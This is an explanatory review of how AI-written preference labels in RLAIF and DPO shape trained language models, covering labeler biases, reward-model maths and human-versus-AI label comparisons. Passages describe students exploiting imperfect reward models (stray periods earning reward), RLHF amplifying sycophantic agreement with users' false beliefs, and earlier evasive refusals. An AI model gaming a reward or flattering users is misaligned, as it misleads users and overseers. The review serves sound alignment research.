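# What AI-written preference labels imprint on the models trained with them

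## How a preference label trains a model

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers follow pre-training with post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given responses word by word. Preference training instead uses preference labels, each of which records that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. At first people wrote these labels, so the method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) for the variant in which a language model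 compares the responses, which is now routine.

The labeler is the person or machine that writes the labels (papers also say judge, critic or annotator), and the student is the model being trained. An AI labeler has its own leanings, and the student may pick up some of them through the labels. An imprint is a difference in the trained student that can be traced to who or what wrote the labels. Following a single comparison through training shows where an imprint could arise.

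### Asking a model for a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The human annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Zuma had left office in 2018, so the facts support the choice. But GPT-4's answer is also longer and more hedged, and the label does not record which of these qualities led the annotator to choose it.

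An AI model can also label the same pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2024) describes one method in unusual detail. The prompt opens with instructions. For helpfulness, these tell the model that it is an expert rater and ask it to choose the most helpful and honest response. A few worked examples may follow. The conversation and the two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2, come next, and the prompt ends with a stub such as "Preferred Response=", so the likely next token is a digit. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the researchers can take the probabilities of "1" and "2" without having the model write the digit, and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.3 against 0.7, which holds more information than a choice between 1 and 2.

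The order of the candidates affects that verdict. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to their labelers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted how often the model chose the same position both times. This happened in 18% of pairs for the large version of Google's PaLM 2, 21% for the small version and 56% for the extra-small version. When the large model stuck to a position, it was nearly always the first, while the smaller two stuck to the second. The remedy is to average the two runs. If the labeler gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.9 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the label becomes 0.8 for that answer and 0.2 for the alternative. A labeler that chose only by position would average 0.5 for each answer, so its label would not push the trained model toward either one.

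The wording of the labeling prompt also affects the labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, the large PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time when the prompt simply asked which summary was better. Agreement rose to 78.0% when the prompt gave detailed criteria and asked the model to reason before choosing, but was only 69.8% when it gave the detailed criteria and eight worked examples without the reasoning step. Lee and colleagues also trained two students that differed only in the labeling prompt, using the plain prompt for one and the detailed prompt with reasoning for the other. People preferred the second student's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length. This is a single pair of students, but it suggests that changing the labeler's instructions can affect the student even when the labeling model stays the same.

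According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the AI labeler now commonly explains its reasoning and then selects an answer, rather than having its token probabilities compared. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that curated preference data with people and AI together, gave its AI labelers almost the same guideline as its human annotators, plus up to eight labeled pairs as examples. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen-3-32B judge every pair 32 times in random order and kept the majority verdict. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. They caution that people may not share a stable verdict. Repetition removes random error but not a leaning present in all 32 votes.

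### From the label to a training signal

The classic route first turns the labels into a reward model, a model that gives any response a score. Developers usually make one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number. To learn scores from comparisons they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

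$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the chance that a response wins depends only on how far its score lies above its rival's. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all labeled pairs:

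$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives both South African answers the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the Ramaphosa answer scores one point higher than the other, and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Adding ten points to every score changes neither the probability nor the loss, since both depend only on the difference between the scores.

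With a soft label of 0.8 for one response and 0.2 for the other, the loss is lowest when the reward model also predicts 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 points between their scores. A hard label keeps pushing the scores apart. The reward model therefore learns how confident the labeler was as well as which response it chose, which is why Lee and colleagues call this step a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behavior into another.

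The reward model must then score responses that nobody has labeled. It cannot separate correctness from length or hedging using one pair. Over many thousands of pairs, any feature regularly found in the preferred responses can raise the score, whether or not the person who wrote the instructions intended it. A consistent bias in the labeler can enter training at this point.

Next the student writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

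$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the student, seen as a set of probabilities over responses, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the student has drifted from that starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. As Liu and colleagues explain, without the penalty a student can exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model without getting any better. The penalty is no guarantee. The students of Lee and colleagues, trained with one, often ended their summaries with stray periods and spaces. The researchers suspected that these earned reward, and stripped them out by program before people rated the text.

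Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. The score of a response is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the student gives that response divided by the probability the starting model gave it. Before training, both ratios equal one and the loss is again 0.69. The loss falls as the Ramaphosa answer gains probability relative to the Zuma answer. This can happen even if both answers become less probable, as long as the Zuma answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

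In standard DPO, the student learns from the texts that the labeler compared, while in reinforcement learning it learns from new texts that it generates itself. Labels are often used in two stages of training. For example, Banerjee and colleagues first fine-tuned each student to reproduce the winning responses and then ran DPO on the full pairs, so the labeler's choices also determined which texts the student would imitate.

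### Direct scoring

A reward model learns from responses that older models wrote. As the student changes, its responses look less and less like that material, and the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the reward model out and letting the labeler rate every response during training, on a scale from 1 to 10. They did not simply take the most likely digit. They computed a weighted average,

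$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. A labeler that put probability 0.5 on an 8, 0.3 on a 7 and 0.2 on a 9 would thus give 7.9 before rescaling. On summaries, people preferred the student trained this way to one trained through a reward model with a labeler of the same size, 60% to 40%; a length correction brought the figure down to 56%. Direct scoring does away with a copying step in which some of the labeler's judgment could get lost. By the same token it exposes the student to the labeler's leanings at first hand, for the whole of training.

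A newer, related method uses a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts. The rubric makes "exactly five" a hard rule and treats engaging language as a softer principle. Typically a model writes the rubric and a model scores each response against it, so AI judgment shapes both the criteria and the scores.

### Why developers use AI labels

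The most obvious reason to use AI labels is price. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of an AI label at less than one cent. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label.

Banerjee and colleagues give the most itemized recent account of costs. They estimate that human-labeled pairs cost $1.30 each in labor alone, based on the crowdworker bill for an earlier data collection, which was at least $60,000 for some 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Their AI-made pairs cost $0.0102 each for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, including the writing of prompts and responses. About 99% of that money went to judging because each pair received 32 votes; one vote on a helpfulness pair cost roughly 0.03 cents. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human-labeled pairs or about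 98,000 AI-made helpfulness pairs.

The price gap between human and AI labels depends heavily on the model and the task, as two studies of simpler labeling work show. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labeling a short comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with a human and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. For sentiment labels, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example with a self-hosted model but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which is close to the cost of crowdworkers (£0.41 for three people to label an example). A developer who has an expensive model reason at length about each preference pair may therefore save very little.

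Human labels are also slow to get. Lambert describes vendors who book specialists weeks ahead and deliver data in weekly batches, with much of the early data likely to be discarded. His rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. "Low bias" seems too generous, since people also favor long and flattering answers. The distinction is still useful because random errors tend to cancel out over a large dataset, while a shared bias does not.

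### Four roles, and four sources of a difference

Besides the student and the labeler, two more parts need filling. A teacher is a model whose own responses serve as training text. An evaluator scores the finished student. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 as teacher, labeler and evaluator, sometimes within one experiment. The casting differs from study to study:

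| Study | Teacher | Compared responses | Labeler | Student | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | none (human-written summaries) | summaries from an OpenAI dataset | PaLM 2 Large | PaLM 2 Extra-Small | people |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude | one from the teacher, one from the student | GPT-4 or Claude | Llama, Mistral and others | same model as the labeler |
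| Banerjee and colleagues, synthetic data | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | two from the teacher | Qwen-3-32B | Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |

Even in studies that appear to separate the roles, the models can overlap. Banerjee and colleagues gave each role to a different model, but their teacher was derived from one of the students, Llama-3.1-8B, and their labeler belongs to the same Qwen family as another student. Lee and colleagues relied on human evaluators for their main results but used a language model to help choose which version of each student the evaluators would see. In their direct-scoring experiment on helpfulness, the labeler and the starting student were the same model.

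Because of these overlaps, two trained students can differ for several reasons. The labels are the obvious one, and only the differences they cause count as an imprint in the strict sense. If two labelers disagree about the South African pair, their students receive opposite signals from the same text.

Differences between trained models can come from the responses being compared as well as from the labels. A labeler can only choose between the candidates, so if both answers named Zuma, no label could teach the student about Ramaphosa. Studies that compare "human data" with "AI data" often change both the responses and the labels. The human and synthetic datasets of Banerjee and colleagues contain different prompts and different responses, so their experiment is useful for deciding which dataset to buy but is a poor test of the labels alone.

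The effect of preference labels also depends on the base model, the pre-trained model from which the student starts. Sharma and colleagues found that AI feedback could add more than ten percentage points to a student's win rate, but with GPT-4 as labeler the smallest Llama gained far less than the others. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B could already summarize before any post-training, and training on 230 human-labeled examples halved its win rate from 0.41 to 0.20. The other two students started near zero and had no such skill to lose, so labels that look harmful in one student can look harmless in another.

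Finally, every result depends on the evaluator. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model and prompt template to label and to evaluate, so that training and testing would reward the same thing. As they acknowledge, the win rate then measures how well a student fits that model's preferences, and a student that had absorbed the labeler's quirks would score higher. An evaluator from a different model family still has preferences of its own. When Banerjee and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's judgments with those of two co-authors on 50 helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. The co-authors agreed with each other on 80% of these comparisons but on only 60% of the summary comparisons.

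## What theory says a biased label can do

Statisticians treat an AI label as a substitute for a human one. In Liu and colleagues' description, the probability that the AI labeler prefers one response replaces the probability that a person does. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls the labeler biased wherever these two probabilities differ. The harm from a difference depends largely on whether its direction is consistent across pairs of responses.

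### Random error and shared bias

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and a faulty program then flips a fifth of the labels at random. A now wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the recorded comparisons. In general, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a preference of $p$ into

$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Every preference moves towards an even split, but none crosses it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49. The developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is preferred, but enough labels will still give the right order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

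A developer who knows the flip rate can even undo the damage on average. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the usual loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where the second term is the loss with the label reversed. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. The price is a worse guarantee on the student's quality, by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.7 when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

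Experiments that deliberately flip labels support this for reward models. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found them fairly robust, with predicted preferences moving towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose. On UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the calibration error (the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy) from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably by making an overconfident model less confident. DPO seems more fragile. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that when 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a safety dataset were flipped, every method it compared got worse as the rate rose, and plain DPO was highly sensitive. Random errors cancel only on average, and a student trained on a limited set of pairs may memorize some of the wrong labels.

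Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that the labels share. Suppose people prefer a short, accurate answer to a long, vague one 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41. An AI labeler scores accuracy as people do but adds 0.6 to the long answer's score for its length. The gap becomes −0.19, and the short answer wins only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, a developer could not tell this from an even split. With 10,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and the developer could confidently but wrongly conclude that people prefer the long answer.

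Adding a small share of human labels does not help much either. Mixing 1,000 human labels into 19,000 AI labels would lift the short answer from 45% to just under 46%. Xia and colleagues warn that such mixing does not in general correct the bias and may reinforce it. Using the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it can work better, but this requires knowing where the labeler goes wrong, whereas correcting for random flips requires only their rate.

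A labeler can pass a check against human choices on a reference dataset and still bias the reward model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a calibrated labeler, one whose stated probabilities match human choices on average. Suppose it gives the longer answer a 70% chance of being preferred both on homework questions and in casual chat, while people prefer the longer answer 80% of the time on homework and 60% in chat. If the reference data contain equal numbers of each, the labeler passes because its errors cancel out. If a developer then collects only chat pairs, the labels overstate people's preference for longer answers by ten percentage points. Methods that save money by selecting the most informative pairs change the mix in this way. The paper also shows that calibration does not guarantee an unbiased reward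 even on the reference data, because the labeler's errors can still correlate with a feature that the reward model uses.

### How training magnifies a small bias

The student's objective is a high reward minus $\beta$ times its drift from the starting model. For a single prompt, some algebra turns that objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

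$$\text{with}\quad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it does not depend on the student. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models are identical. The best student is therefore $\pi^{*}$, which gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO trains toward the same student.

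If the labeler gives a bonus of 0.2 to a stylistic feature, such as a closing summary, it will pick the response with that feature 55% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Few spot checks would catch this bias. In the ideal student, the odds of the feature rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 7.4, so a feature found in 10% of the starting model's responses would appear in about 45% of the student's.

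| β | Factor on the odds | Feature starts at 1% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2% | 12% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 98% |

In the top row, where $\beta=1$, the student's odds shift by exactly as much as the labeler's did. Any smaller $\beta$ magnifies the shift. These figures are illustrative rather than predictive because they assume that the bonus is independent of everything else that affects the reward and that training produces the ideal student.

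A leaning can affect the trained model even if only some of the labels have it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through a case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose preference has shifted by 15 percentage points. The overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the score gap. With $\beta=0.1$, that would multiply the odds by about 3.3.

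*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis, focusing on the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. It shows that the change in a feature's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the feature's frequency in the starting model. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false claim, training therefore increases that agreement only slightly, unless the reward for it is very large.

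They also show that a labeler's average leaning does not determine the direction of the change. Suppose that responses correcting the user all score 0, while 95% of the agreeing ones score −0.1 and the other 5% score 0.5. Agreement then scores lower on average. With $\beta=1$, the odds of agreement fall by about 6%. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponential gives much more weight to the few agreeing responses with high scores, and the odds rise almost eightfold, though a developer who checked only average scores would expect them to fall.

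Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behavior on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had an instruction-tuned model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. This supports the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence about training, because selecting among finished responses doesn't change the model.

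Real training may stop well short of the ideal student. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with $\beta=0.02$. At that setting, a bonus of 0.2 would in theory multiply the odds of a feature by about 22,000, but their 600-step run is unlikely to come close. The value of $\beta$ also means little without the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and developers often rescale rewards during training. A reward model may also fail to isolate the feature, or the responses that contain it may be worse in other ways and lose more reward than the bonus adds.

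Training can also produce a larger effect than the illustration shows. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate some unusual responses, and that optimization steers the student towards those responses. The simple formula fixes the bonus at 0.2, but a reward model that learned "longer is better" from answers of ordinary length may keep adding reward at lengths no labeler saw.

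### Two limits on the imprint

A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the outcome was 99% predictable, the label carries 0.08 bits, which fits Liu and colleagues' observation that near-certain comparisons contribute little to estimating a reward. Randomly flipping a fifth of the labels lowers the maximum from one bit to 0.28.

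A binary preference label carries at most one bit, so a dataset of 50,000 pairs holds at most 50,000 bits of the labeler's judgment, or about six kilobytes. By comparison, a student trained to reproduce a 300-token response would receive 150 bits from that single example if each token carried half a bit. Preference labels can therefore convey little of a labeler's knowledge or overall writing style, but they can convey a simple bias. About 400 comparisons between otherwise equal responses are enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. The one-bit limit does not apply to the soft labels and ten-point scores that Lee and colleagues used.

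The other limit is the supply of candidate responses. In the formula for the ideal student, a response with zero starting probability stays at zero, and a factor of 7.4 raises a feature found in one response in a million to only about seven in a million. Scarcity also limits the labels, because a gap between responses with a feature and responses without it can come only from pairs that contain one of each, as Shapira and colleagues show. If the feature occurs in 10% of responses, 18% of random pairs qualify. If it occurs in 1%, only about 2% do.

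Repeated rounds loosen this second limit. If a developer repeats the process with the same labeler, starting from the trained student, the feature's odds rise by the same factor again. In the illustration, the feature would go from 10% to 45% after one round and 86% after two. Each round also produces more of the mixed pairs in which the labeler's preference can affect the label.

### Are human labels less biased?

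Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but little biased, and AI labels are the reverse. He offers it as practical guidance, without measurements. The claim that human labels are noisy holds up fairly well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, reports how far three annotators agreed on pairs chosen to differ in a particular feature. The study excluded ties and fully split votes, then scored a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Average agreement was 86% for vagueness but only 72% for length. Because the lowest possible score is 67%, the figure for length implies that all three annotators agreed on only about one example in six, which is not clearly better than guessing.

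Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that fitting one reward to all of them can itself bias the result.

The description of human labels as "low bias" is harder to defend. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data in which people were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Research reviewed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk shows that annotators' beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic, and that language datasets align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not remove such leanings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also hypothesize that stressful working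 conditions push raters towards emotionally validating answers, but this has not been tested. They say that most evidence of strain comes from content moderation and little comes from preference ranking.

Part of the disagreement over the rule is about what counts as bias. Xia and colleagues define it as a departure from human preferences, so by their definition human labels drawn from the target population are unbiased, even when they favor flattery. If the aim is a truthful or useful student model, both human and AI labels can be biased, and the rule becomes an empirical claim with little evidence to support it.

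A better argument for human labels is that people do not all share the same leanings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. A single AI labeler is the extreme case, because the same leanings affect every label it writes. In a large and varied group of people, some individual quirks may cancel out, though not the ones that nearly everyone shares.

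Shapira and colleagues instead see some support in their results for using feedback from written rules or models to avoid inheriting human biases. That would work only if the labeler did not already have those biases. Developers usually train labeler models on preference data too, and a labeler that learned from people to reward agreement could pass on that bias more consistently than the people did.

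## Human and AI labels compared side by side

The most direct way to look for an imprint is to train two copies of the same model, with the same procedure, on the same prompts and response pairs, changing only who wrote the labels. Few published experiments come close to this, and the best-known early one was not designed to isolate the effect of the labels' source.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model to label responses for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, instead of saying "I can't answer that" as Anthropic's earlier models often did.

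In the first stage, a model already trained on human helpfulness labels answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticized its answers in light of a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers to produce the starting student. In the second stage, the student wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate pre-trained model chose between them. Each labeling prompt contained one of 16 principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers mixed the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

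Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better response at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the new student more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new student was also almost never evasive.

These students differed in more than their labels. The student trained on AI labels started from a model already trained on answers rewritten to be harmless, while the one trained on human labels started from a plain pre-trained model. The two sets of harmlessness labels also covered different responses.

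The instructions to people also changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it simply asked workers about harmlessness, and an evasive answer is harmless. For the final test, it told a different pool of workers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The evaluators therefore marked down the model trained on human labels for behavior those labels had rewarded, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this probably lowered its score.

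The experiment shows more about how details of the AI labels can affect a student. With too much training, the student became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers. When the labeler reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and students trained on them gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers also seemed to help. The researchers judged some of these changes by reading samples rather than counting, and they did not check whether human labels would produce similar habits under the same conditions.

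### The same responses with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues at Google came much closer to a fair test. They took datasets in which people had already compared pairs of responses, had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The summary dataset had 92,000 pairs. The two dialogue datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, came from Anthropic's earlier work and had more than 40,000 training pairs each. For each task, both students started from the same version of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The summary task still had one small mismatch: its two reward models started from different versions of that model, because each kind of label worked better with a different one.

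People ranked the responses to summary and helpfulness prompts without ties. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first student named. "Baseline" is the model before preference training, and the corrected figures estimate what that share would have been if both responses had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, corrected |
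|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Labeler of the student's size against baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

The differences between the students trained on human and AI labels were not statistically significant in either task. In summarization, length explains a good part of both students' gain over the baseline but little of the difference between them, because both wrote longer summaries. The AI-labeled student's summaries averaged 164 characters, the human-labeled student's 161 and the baseline's 132.

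For harmlessness, people rated each response separately. They called 88% of the AI-labeled student's responses harmless, against 76% for the human-labeled student and 64% for the baseline. The difference between the AI-labeled and human-labeled students was significant, and correcting for length widened it slightly, to 91% against 78%. This doesn't show that AI labels made a better assistant, because a student that refused every request would score close to 100%, and the researchers did not report how useful these students were.

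It is also unclear why the AI labels did better here. The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices better in all three tasks (79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness), but people did not prefer the student trained with it. One labeler applying one instruction may give a less noisy signal than many crowdworkers, but Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation.

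### Weaker labelers and mixed labels

Lee and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment with a smaller labeler, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which was the same size as the student. It matched human labels much less often than the large labeler (62.7% vs. 78.0%), but its student did nearly as well, beating the baseline in 68% of comparisons rather than 71%. That difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and both students scored 59% after the length correction.

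The experiment with two labeling prompts suggests the opposite. The second prompt's labels agreed with human labels only two percentage points more often than the plain prompt's, yet people clearly preferred the student trained on the second prompt's labels. They did so even though the reward model trained on the plain prompt's labels predicted human choices better (77.9% against 74.2%). Agreement with human labels seems to be a poor guide to the student's quality.

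Direct scoring did at least as well as the usual method, even though the labeler was again the Extra-Small model. In helpful dialogue, the labeler and the starting student were the same model, and the trained student beat that model 66% of the time, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger labeler.

Combining human and AI labels did not help. A student trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a student trained on human labels alone, and people preferred the two students about equally. If human and AI labelers made independent mistakes, combining their labels should have canceled some of them out. Perhaps the mistakes overlapped, or the human dataset was already large enough that more labels added little. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting far more AI labels than human ones, or training a student on AI labels first and then asking people to compare that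 student's responses.

Small differences between these experiments should not carry much weight. The standard recipe with AI labels beat the summary baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in the comparison of prompts. With human labels, the length-corrected figure was 61% in one experiment and 67% in another. The researchers also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement there after correction for length, so their finding of equal performance comes from tasks where preference training worked.

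### How often the labels agree

With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. The summary figure is inflated because Lee and colleagues included only pairs on which the human annotator was confident.

A labeler cannot reach 100% on such a test, because people disagree. On the summary dataset, two annotators agreed 73–77% of the time. Suppose the rate is 75% and every annotator has the same chance of siding with the majority view on every pair. That chance is then about 85%, because 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75. A perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual annotator about 85% of the time. By this rough calculation, a labeler that scores 78% could improve by about 7 points, rather than 22.

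*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found lower agreement on general instructions, where labelers could also declare a tie. Agreement between a fourth person and the majority of three others was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side chose a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, scored 60.5% on the same test. Despite the similar scores, the model and the fourth person may have made different mistakes.

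The order of the responses can shift agreement between AI and human labels by several percentage points. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), agreement was 63.0% when the response that people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. PaLM 2 Large had instead favored the first response, so a correction that suits one labeler can be wrong for another.

Two AI labelers may disagree as much as an AI and a person do. Xia and colleagues report that a small and a larger Qwen3 model agreed on 62% of dialogue pairs, while the larger Qwen3 model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b agreed on 78% of summary pairs. An effect measured with one AI labeler's labels therefore may not hold for another's.

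Human labels also partly reflect the taste of the researchers who collect them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The company tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The team behind the Reddit summary dataset also wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". An AI labeler that matches 78% of that dataset's labels is therefore partly matching the team's taste, which the annotators had learned to apply.

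### Ratings and rankings

The way a developer asks for a judgment can also change the label. A labeler can choose between two responses directly, or rate each one separately so that the developer can pick the one with the higher score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still uses the second approach. A model rates each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

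Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating responses individually gives the same preferences as comparing them in pairs. They used Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to generate five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, and people did the same for a smaller sample. Preferences inferred from the ratings matched the direct comparisons in only 42% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 41% for people.

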